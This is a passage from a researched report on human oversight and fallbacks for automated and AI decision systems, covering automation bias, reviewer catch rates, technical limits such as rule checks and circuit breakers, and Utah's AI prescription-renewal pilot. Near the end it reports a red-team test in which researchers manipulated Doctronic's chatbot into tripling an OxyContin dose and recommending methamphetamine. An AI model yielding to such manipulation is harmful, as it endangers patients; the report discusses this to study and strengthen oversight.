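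During the blackout Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking was a much better safe state than waiting in the road, but someone had to look at the whole city and give the order. The company has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also relaxes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution, and the company has not shown how the change will affect crashes.

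An earthquake would be a harder test because it could bring down mobile networks as well as power lines. Remote staff cannot advise a car without a mobile connection, so each car needs to be able to pull off the road by itself.

### People and paper fail too

An opponent of these precautions could reply that disasters also stop people from working and destroy paper records. A fire at a US military records centre in St Louis in 1973 destroyed at least 16 million personnel files, and the centre had no duplicates. In San Francisco's blackout, human drivers also got stuck at dark junctions, and police had to direct traffic. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI struggles with crises unlike anything in its training data, but they accept that stress and information overload make human decisions worse too, and conclude that neither AI nor people are sufficient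 alone.

A manual fallback can reduce the risk of total failure more than another copy of the main system, even if clerks are less reliable than computers, because the two often fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, two data centres with a tenth of their failures in common had a 0.00108 probability of failing together, and a third centre reduced it only to 0.00100. Adding a paper office instead would reduce it to about 0.0002, even if the office failed one time in five, provided its failures were independent of the data centres'.

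A fallback can be digital and still be independent of the system it replaces. When the Daejeon fire stopped South Korea's system for reporting infectious diseases, the country's disease control agency took urgent reports by telephone. Within a day it had also set up online forms on a commercial service that did not depend on the burned centre. For 21 less urgent diseases, the forms recorded 3,913 cases, while the official system later showed 4,098 for the same period. Some of the difference probably came from cases that laboratories confirmed afterwards.

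An organisation can test whether its fallback is independent of the main system by switching that system off. According to the committee, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, tests its backup by cutting all power to its headquarters without warning. Such drills interrupt services, so they need the support of the organisation's head.

Volume is a harder problem than independence. If a flood disables the rent agency's software, the agency cannot find 250 clerks to decide 10,000 claims a day, even if enough people still know how to do the work. The flood will also bring new claims from people who have lost their homes. The few available clerks could decide those emergency claims while the agency keeps paying existing tenants last month's amount. It can make those payments only if it has stored a recent payment list somewhere the flood cannot reach and arranged for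 a bank to accept the list without the agency's software.

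## How well people check and replace automated systems

If a flood knocks out the rent agency's software, the clerks who take over must be able to decide a claim from start to finish. On an ordinary day, the clerks who supervise the software must instead find a few wrong decisions among thousands of right ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first job handover and the second error detection. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other. A clerk with 20 years' experience may decide claims well by hand but stop noticing errors after a morning of reading correct files.

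### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation makes it harder for people to check a system and to take over from it, as Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who keep the hardest work but lose the routine work that gave them practice for it.

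An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when she takes over. She will also be taking over because something has gone wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual, and she will know less about the state of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

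Experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails, and FirstEnergy's operators did not notice when theirs failed in 2003. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

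It is also odd for a company to install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She argued from earlier studies of industrial operators and did not measure how much skill people lose or how many errors they miss. Later experiments have measured some of this.

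### People and AI deciding together

The broadest evidence on checking comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper compares them using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

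People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most human review works.

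Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the people's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right on 95% of the bird images and 88% of the reviews. There was room to improve on both tasks, but only if people could tell which answer to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

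A rule that puts a person in charge of a more accurate system may therefore increase errors. However, the experiments mostly used laboratory tasks, and their results varied greatly. They also measured average performance, which is a poor guide to performance on the worst days. A reviewer who slightly lowers a system's accuracy on ordinary days could still be worth employing if she would stop it when a shared fault makes every decision wrong.

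The experiments may also have understated how well people can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and found that a typical participant had no practice round, saw about 30 cases in a single session and never learned which answers were correct. Only 10 papers included a condition with that feedback. In those conditions, the combinations of people and AI tended to do better (g = 0.34), although the interval (−0.01 to 0.69) just includes zero.

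The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference on average. In the re-analysis, explanations went with worse results when people got no feedback (−0.31) and perhaps better results when they did (0.30, though the interval includes zero). A plausible reason is that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not it is right, and people need to see some outcomes before they can judge whether a convincing answer is correct. No experiment in the set varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern.

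Many deployers would have to create this feedback themselves. If a clerk at the rent agency approves a wrong refusal, she won't hear about the mistake unless the tenant appeals. The agency could fully investigate a sample of closed cases and tell each clerk whether she decided hers correctly.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers control which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had prepared the suggestions, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

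| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. In a clinic, errors would probably be rarer than 12 in 40, which could make them harder to catch, but radiologists would have months to learn a product's weaknesses, which could help.

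In the earlier example of the lender, review cost $100,000 a month and saved $1.05 million because reviewers caught 85% of failures. If they caught only 45.5%, like the very experienced radiologists, review would save $457,500. At the inexperienced group's 19.8%, it would save $72,000, less than it costs. Loan officers' catch rates may differ from radiologists', but a lender that has never measured its reviewers' rate cannot know which of these figures is closest to its own saving.

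The problem also affects doctors trained in AI when they use language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The group given suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. The course did not remove the problem, though the trial could not measure how much it helped because every participant had taken it.

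People also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports over-reliance or related biases in 10 of them. It also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and some who lost trust after seeing an error even though the system was performing as expected.

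Doctors may behave differently in real clinics than in tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared clinical notes from doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes from doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. The comparison does not show whether the doctors noticed the chatbot's mistakes, and the notes would look just as similar if they had ignored it.

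### Looking for rare errors

Most experiments give people far more wrong answers than they would see at work. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. She rejects 7 wrong outputs and about 49 correct ones, so only about one in eight of her rejections is right.

In general, if a share e of outputs is wrong, the reviewer catches a share c of those and wrongly rejects a share f of the rest, then

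share of rejections that are right = ce / (ce + f(1 − e))

With c at 70% and f at 5%, improving the software makes the reviewer look worse:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 10 | 7 | 49.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 50 | 1.4% |

If each rejection reverses the decision, the review adds more errors than it removes. The software alone made 10 errors. With her review there are about 52, including the 3 she missed and the 49 she introduced. For the review to reduce errors, she would have to wrongly reject fewer than 0.7% of the correct outputs. The agency could send her 56 rejections to a senior clerk instead of reversing them, but even if the senior clerk decides 90% of those files correctly, about 9 errors would remain, only slightly fewer than the original 10.

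Some errors do more harm than others, and a count of errors leaves that out. If the 1,000 outputs are refusals of rent support, wrongly reversing a refusal costs the agency some money, while a tenant who is wrongly refused may lose her home. The first reviewer prevents 7 of the worse errors but introduces 49 lesser ones, so the review is worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than about seven times as much harm as wrongly reversing one. A hospital or an agency can make that judgement openly before it decides who reviews what.

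The reviewer will notice that seven in eight of her objections are mistaken. She may reasonably start to object less often, but she would then also catch fewer errors. On the day a shared fault corrupts every file, she would let more of the bad files through than she would have before.

Some AI agents ask the user for permission before each risky step. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect supervisor approves 99% of them, and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%. A company therefore can't tell from a high approval rate whether the supervision works. It would need to know how many of the harmful requests users refused, which it could measure by having the agent make some harmful requests in a test environment. Requests can also be hard to check, because the user may have to work out what a long command will do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review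 of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify.

### Skill after months of assistance

People who take over from an automated system must still be able to do the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and in late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

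Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, in examinations with the software switched off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

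The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's commentary, Zhou (2025) doubts that the adjustments removed all the differences. She also notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal, and the time they take strongly affects how many they find. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before and slightly more cancers (8 against 6), so the study does not show that patients were harmed.

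Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years, so the doctors may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when the software was on. If that habit carried over to days when the software was off, a reminder might fix it faster than retraining.

The usual remedy is regular practice without the system, and the doctors were already getting a great deal of it because the centres switched the software on or off according to the date. Of the examinations counted after the software was introduced, 648 were done without AI and 734 with it. If the drop is real, doing nearly half their work without AI did not prevent it.

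A loss of this size would still not be a good reason to refuse the software. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 points. If a clinic gains 8 points on days when the software runs and loses 6 when it doesn't, its average detection rate rises as long as the software runs on more than 43% of days. That comparison is rough because it combines different studies. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the trials may overstate the gain, if the doctors in their unaided groups had already got worse through using AI. A clinic whose software almost never fails would keep nearly all of the benefit, but patients examined during an outage would get a worse examination than they would have had before the clinic bought the software.

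All 19 doctors had learned to work without the software, so the study did not test Bainbridge's worry about their successors. Doctors who train with the software from the first day may never build the skill that these doctors seem to have partly lost.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight wrongly assume people can provide it. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote him as writing that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". He also objected that such policies make faulty and controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. A government can, for example, answer complaints about a bad scoring tool by pointing to the official who signs off each result. Green proposed institutional oversight instead, under which an agency would have to justify using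 an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human review it relies on will work, and submit both to public scrutiny before using the algorithm.

The trials support much of the first claim, but "unable" is too strong. Very experienced radiologists rated nearly half of the misleading cases correctly, and people improved on the AI wherever they were better at the task than it was. Green's argument is most persuasive when a person is worse at the task than the system, has no extra information and has little time. A clerk who has to review 500 files in an eight-hour day, for example, has less than a minute for each.

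Robodebt supports the case for both institutional oversight and review by individual officials. Its averaging rule was unlawful, so officials could not have fixed it by checking the arithmetic of individual debts, and only an institution could have stopped the scheme. But the compliance officers the scheme replaced were effective reviewers because they could get information that was not in the computer. An agency that accepts Green's argument should still keep that kind of review.

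### Designs for better oversight

Gaube and colleagues respond to such criticism by specifying that an overseer needs training for the role, enough time, information about how the system is performing, and the power to change or stop it. They warn that bad designs make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add incentives. For example, a clerk who must justify each rejection in writing, but not each approval, has a reason to approve.

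These conditions are sensible, but Gaube and colleagues propose them as a framework and do not test whether they reduce harm. The evidence for other designs is uneven:

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rating the reliability of each AI answer | One randomised trial, with a benefit |
| Explaining the AI's answers | Many experiments, with no clear benefit on average |
| Showing reviewers how cases turned out | Comparison between studies, with a tentative benefit |
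| Giving people and AI separate parts of a task | Three experiments, with a benefit that could be chance |
| Time, information, authority and training together | Proposed |
| Regular practice without the system | Proposed by Bainbridge; the colonoscopy results are discouraging |

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial in the first row, involved 72 physicians with AI training. They assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three contained serious deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw two cues. The first was a general one that showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The second gave an accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging ratings from three different language models. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher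 than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is encouraging for an intervention that needs so few resources, though the trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. If the three models make the same mistake as the first, the traffic light turns green on a wrong answer, and the physician may then trust that answer more than she would have without the light.

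Reviewers are most effective at detecting widespread faults, and they can do this by checking a random sample of decisions. Reading all 10,000 of the rent agency's daily decisions takes about 110 staff, but one clerk can read a random 100. If a fault makes 5% of decisions wrong and she recognises 70% of the errors she sees, she has a 97% chance of finding at least one that day. If only 100 of the 10,000 are wrong, for unrelated reasons, she will catch fewer than one on average, so tenants still need a way to appeal. To check each decision, she needs the original payslips as well as the software's summary.

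Planted errors can measure the catch rate directly. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The rent agency could add 50 files with known errors to a batch of 1,000 and remove them before they take effect. If its reviewers find 35, their catch rate is about 70%, give or take 13 points. The extra errors would also make the work less discouraging, because 46% of rejections would be right instead of 12%. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would stop trusting it. The agency can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors and by revealing each one as soon as the reviewer has decided. However, the agency can plant only the kinds of error it has already thought of.

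To keep operators able to take over, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended that operators also practise general ways of solving problems. The rent agency could ask each clerk to decide a few real claims a day before seeing the software's answer, which would give the clerk practice and the agency an independent check on the software. Budzyń and colleagues call for research into a related idea for doctors, techniques that force them to think before they accept a machine's answer.

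### When people contained a failure

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be false and reported a malfunction. He was able to catch the error because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and could check the warning against ground radar, which did not confirm the launch.

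People have also taken over successfully. Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015 by closing breakers manually, and US controllers kept talking to aircraft during the FAA's ground stop in 2026. In both cases, some of the equipment they needed still worked without the failed part.

Such cases show that people can contain a failure, but they are weak evidence of how often people will, because historians write about famous rescues while hardly anyone records the times a supervisor overrode a system that was right.

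People also need enough time to step in. Petrov had minutes to decide, and the Ukrainian crews had hours, but the Therac-25 delivered its overdoses in less than a second. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

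## Technical limits that contain a failure

A wrong decision does harm only if the system can carry it out. Engineers can therefore reduce the harm without making the system more accurate, by limiting what it can do, how fast it can act and how long it can run unchecked. Many of these limits also work in the seconds before a supervisor notices a problem.

### Narrow permissions

The software that scores claims at the rent agency needs to read wage records but not to change anyone's bank details. If its account lacks that permission, neither a fault nor an intruder using the account can redirect a payment. Shelby recommends giving AI components permissions that cover only what they need and expire quickly.

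The main drawback of narrow permissions is the staff time needed to work out what each task requires. If staff leave something out, the task stops, and in a hurry to restart it they may grant too much. Narrow permissions also don't prevent mistakes within the system's own job, so software allowed to refuse claims can still wrongly refuse all of them.

### Independent checks before an action

A rule check is a small program that sits between the decision system and the outside world and rejects forbidden actions. The rent agency's check might hold back any refusal based on an income figure more than 10% above the income on the tenant's payslips.

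Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, has required US brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange to run such checks. Their systems must block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is outside set bounds. The broker, rather than its customer, must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

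The SEC's market access rule protects the market only if brokers build the controls it requires. Knight Capital was subject to the rule in 2012 but had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it.

A check can also be too easy to override. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader dismissed a pop-up that listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million and criticised it for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket.

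Hard blocks also stop the occasional unusual order that is correct. A check that relies on the same forged payslip as the scoring software will approve the same mistake.

### Limits on rate and value

A cap on the number of actions limits the harm from faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose the agency's software decides 10,000 claims a day and normally refuses about 1,000. If the claims are independent, the daily number of refusals has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30, so a cap of 1,300 would almost never interfere with ordinary work. If a fault made the software refuse every claim one day, 1,300 refusals would go out and 8,700 would wait for a clerk.

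The cap doesn't stop slow faults. A fault that adds 100 wrong refusals a day never reaches the cap, but after 100 days it has harmed 10,000 tenants. Attackers can also stay below a limit. If the software may pay out no more than $500 at a time, a thief can take $499 a hundred times, so the agency also needs a limit on the total. The cap does the most harm when circumstances really change. After a flood, a limit on emergency payments could delay money to people who have just lost their homes.

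### Gradual release and rollback

In a gradual release, an organisation first tries a new version on a small share of cases. If the agency starts with 1% of claims, a version that refuses everyone harms 100 tenants a day instead of 10,000. Smaller faults take longer to detect. If the new version doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%, a week's trial will contain about 14 errors instead of 7, and the agency will see them only if clerks check all 700 cases.

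On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. After 78 minutes the company rolled back the update, returning to the previous version, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A trial on a few thousand machines would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates of this kind in stages.

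Security companies have a reason to release updates quickly, since a customer who waits a week for one is exposed for that week. Rollback also restores only the software, not a tenancy that someone lost before the rollback.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts a system when a measurement crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges use one called a market-wide circuit breaker. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another pause, and a fall of 20% ends the day's trading. The first two thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

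The exchanges introduced these thresholds in 2013 and first used them in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Trading halted | Fall in the index by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Each time, trading stopped across the exchanges and then resumed, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The claim that they worked as intended is well supported, but their effect on the market is harder to establish, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them, and on three of the four days the index ended lower than when trading stopped.

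Badly chosen thresholds can make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two thresholds were so close, traders had reason to sell before the market shut. Prices crossed both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule the next day.

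An attacker can also shut down a service by feeding it readings that cross the threshold and trigger a stop. This is another reason for the rent agency to let a stop block new refusals but not existing payments.

### Backups and safe states

A backup that runs the same program, as FirstEnergy's did, has the same faults. Using different code helps, but less than one might hope, because different programmers tend to find the same cases difficult. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On more than 1,200 of a million test inputs, at least two versions failed, far more than if their errors had been independent. A backup with different code also requires paying for two systems and deciding which to believe when they disagree.

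A safe state has running costs too. If the agency keeps paying 100,000 tenants last month's amount of $800 each, and 2% of them no longer qualify, it overpays by $1.6 million a month. The agency may still prefer that to leaving the other 98,000 without rent money.

Safe states matter most in operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. In December 2025, nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Its four principles, listed in CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025), are to understand AI's risks, assess whether each use is justified, set up governance, and build in safety and security. The agencies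 warn that a model of an industrial process can drift from how the plant really behaves, and that AI can lead operators to bypass safety procedures. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions for such equipment.

The guidance is not binding. Its advice on language models follows the lesson of the Therac-25 that a safeguard against physical harm should be simpler than the system it guards and separate from it.

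### Manual operation and the AI resilience gap

Shelby argues that rules on trustworthy AI leave a gap, because a bank's model can be accurate, fair and well documented, yet the bank may be unable to serve customers if the model's supplier fails. His framework, published in July 2026, sorts AI systems by how critical they are and how easily the organisation could manage without them. A critical system with no alternative belongs in Tier 1 and needs an exit plan and the board's attention. If the organisation could replace a critical system with another model, fixed rules or staff, the system belongs in Tier 2, and the organisation should rehearse the switch. Tiers 3 and 4 are for less critical systems.

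Shelby mainly argues that a written fallback is not a control unless there are resources behind it. People count as a fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often. In one of his examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a learned model. If the bank scraps the old rules and has no other way to monitor payments, the model belongs in Tier 1, even if a document lists a fallback. In another, a chatbot belongs in Tier 2 only while the bank keeps a call centre large enough to take over. Cutting the centre's staff to save money would quietly move the chatbot towards Tier 1.

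The framework also requires an organisation to decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure, so that the fallback can be triggered when a model gets worse but stays online. Shelby accepts that this is difficult with a rented model, which the supplier may change without notice. The framework is one author's proposal for financial firms, and nobody has tested whether it reduces harm, but Ukraine's manual recovery from the 2015 attack supports its claim about fallbacks.

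*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) offers a way to notice when an organisation is losing that ability. It defines "automation debt" as the share of a process's working time that software has taken over, and sets a warning at 80%. Suppose a rent claim takes 30 minutes by hand, including 4 minutes to choose the outcome. If software does everything except choose the outcome, the share is 26/30, or 87%, which triggers the warning.

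The warning does not apply if a regulator requires human involvement at any step. That exemption looks too generous, because a clerk who spends four minutes approving results may satisfy the law without being able to gather and analyse the evidence herself.

### Which safeguard helps against which failure

| Safeguard | Software faults | Cyberattacks | Infrastructure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit which records a fault can change | Limit what a stolen account can do | Little help |
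| Independent rule checks | Block outputs that break a written rule | Block forbidden actions, unless the attacker also controls the check's data | Can reject corrupted readings |
| Rate and value limits | Contain sudden faults but miss slow ones | Contain theft, unless it stays below the limit | Can delay emergency decisions |
| Gradual release and rollback | Expose a bad update on a few cases | Slow a tampered update, but also delay security fixes | Little help |
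| Automatic stops | End a runaway fault quickly | Interrupt an attack, but an attacker can trigger them | Prevent action on missing data |
| Diverse backups | Help if the code differs | Help if the logins and suppliers differ | Help if the site, power and network differ |
| Safe state | Limits harm during repair | Limits harm during investigation | Works if it needs none of the lost equipment |
| Manual operation | Works if staff still have the skill | Works if staff have records they can trust | Works if staff can reach the records and equipment |

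No single safeguard covers all three columns well, and the first four do little once a data centre has burned down.

### Handing over in stages

A staged handover transfers authority to the system gradually, as in a gradual software release. An organisation first runs the system in parallel with its staff, who still make every decision. Next, the system makes each decision and a person approves it. If the results are good enough, people then check only a sample of the decisions.

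The main danger is moving on too early. During full supervision, the final results include the reviewers' corrections, so they make the system look better than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. If the system is right in a share s of cases and reviewers correct a share c of its errors, then

share right after review = s + (1 − s)c

If the system gets 67% of decisions right (s = 0.67) and reviewers correct 70% of its errors (c = 0.7), about 90% of final decisions are right. A manager who looks only at that last figure may conclude that the reviewers are no longer needed, although without them about a third of decisions would be wrong. The organisation should therefore judge the system on its output before reviewers correct it.

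Azevedo's model also gives the share of cases people must review to meet a target p:

share to review ≥ (p − s) / ((1 − s)c)

If the system is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the cases they review, they must review about 85% of cases for 80% of decisions to be right. If they reviewed only 10% of cases, 58% of decisions would be right. These results come from theory and simulation, and the formulas assume that reviewers never overturn a correct decision, which real reviewers often do.

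### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged handover on patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the industry's regulator agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, allows software from the start-up Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days.

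A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software compares the prescription with Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, and asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms and other drugs. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician. Either party can end the agreement at any time.

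The agreement sets three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are small. If 250 patients came to no serious harm, the state could be 95% confident only that each patient's risk was below about 1.2%. The approved list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug on average. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a stricter threshold of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much better test. Sampling is even worse at catching rare faults. If the software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100, they have less than a 10% chance each month of seeing a fault that affects one renewal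 in 1,000.

Doctronic's pre-launch evidence was also indirect. Its software had matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but those patients had new complaints, whereas a prescription renewal depends on whether a long-term drug is still right for the patient.

The first five months of results are more useful because they show the software's decisions before correction. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. If no physician had reviewed them, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have been renewed without information a physician wanted. Physicians also judged 31% of the referrals overcautious,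 but the state welcomed that caution in a new system.

Not all of those 65 patients would have come to harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements so far as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the physicians judged each case from information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about. A stronger test would have some physicians interview patients themselves and decide before seeing the software's answer.

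The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer only for the first phase, because in the second a patient may have taken the drug before a physician reviews the decision.

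The state later accepted some of the clinical criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the rest of its class from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding, a physician's visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. Yet the memorandum also defended the list on the grounds that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list was evidently less safe than the state had assumed, and outside clinicians helped find the problem.

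The memorandum also acknowledges that the software usually has only a record of drugs dispensed, so it may miss failing kidneys or a recent pregnancy unless the patient mentions them. The office decided against requiring access to full medical records, partly because many Utahns have no regular doctor and would lose access to the service. It cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking prescribed medicines, so delay also does harm. But the office had no robust evidence yet that the pilot was reducing that harm.

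In an outside test, the security company Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's AI into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). MedCity News (2026) describes the target as Doctronic's chatbot, so the test does not show that Utah's version would send such a prescription to a pharmacy. According to SC Media, Doctronic and the state responded that the pilot cannot refill controlled drugs.

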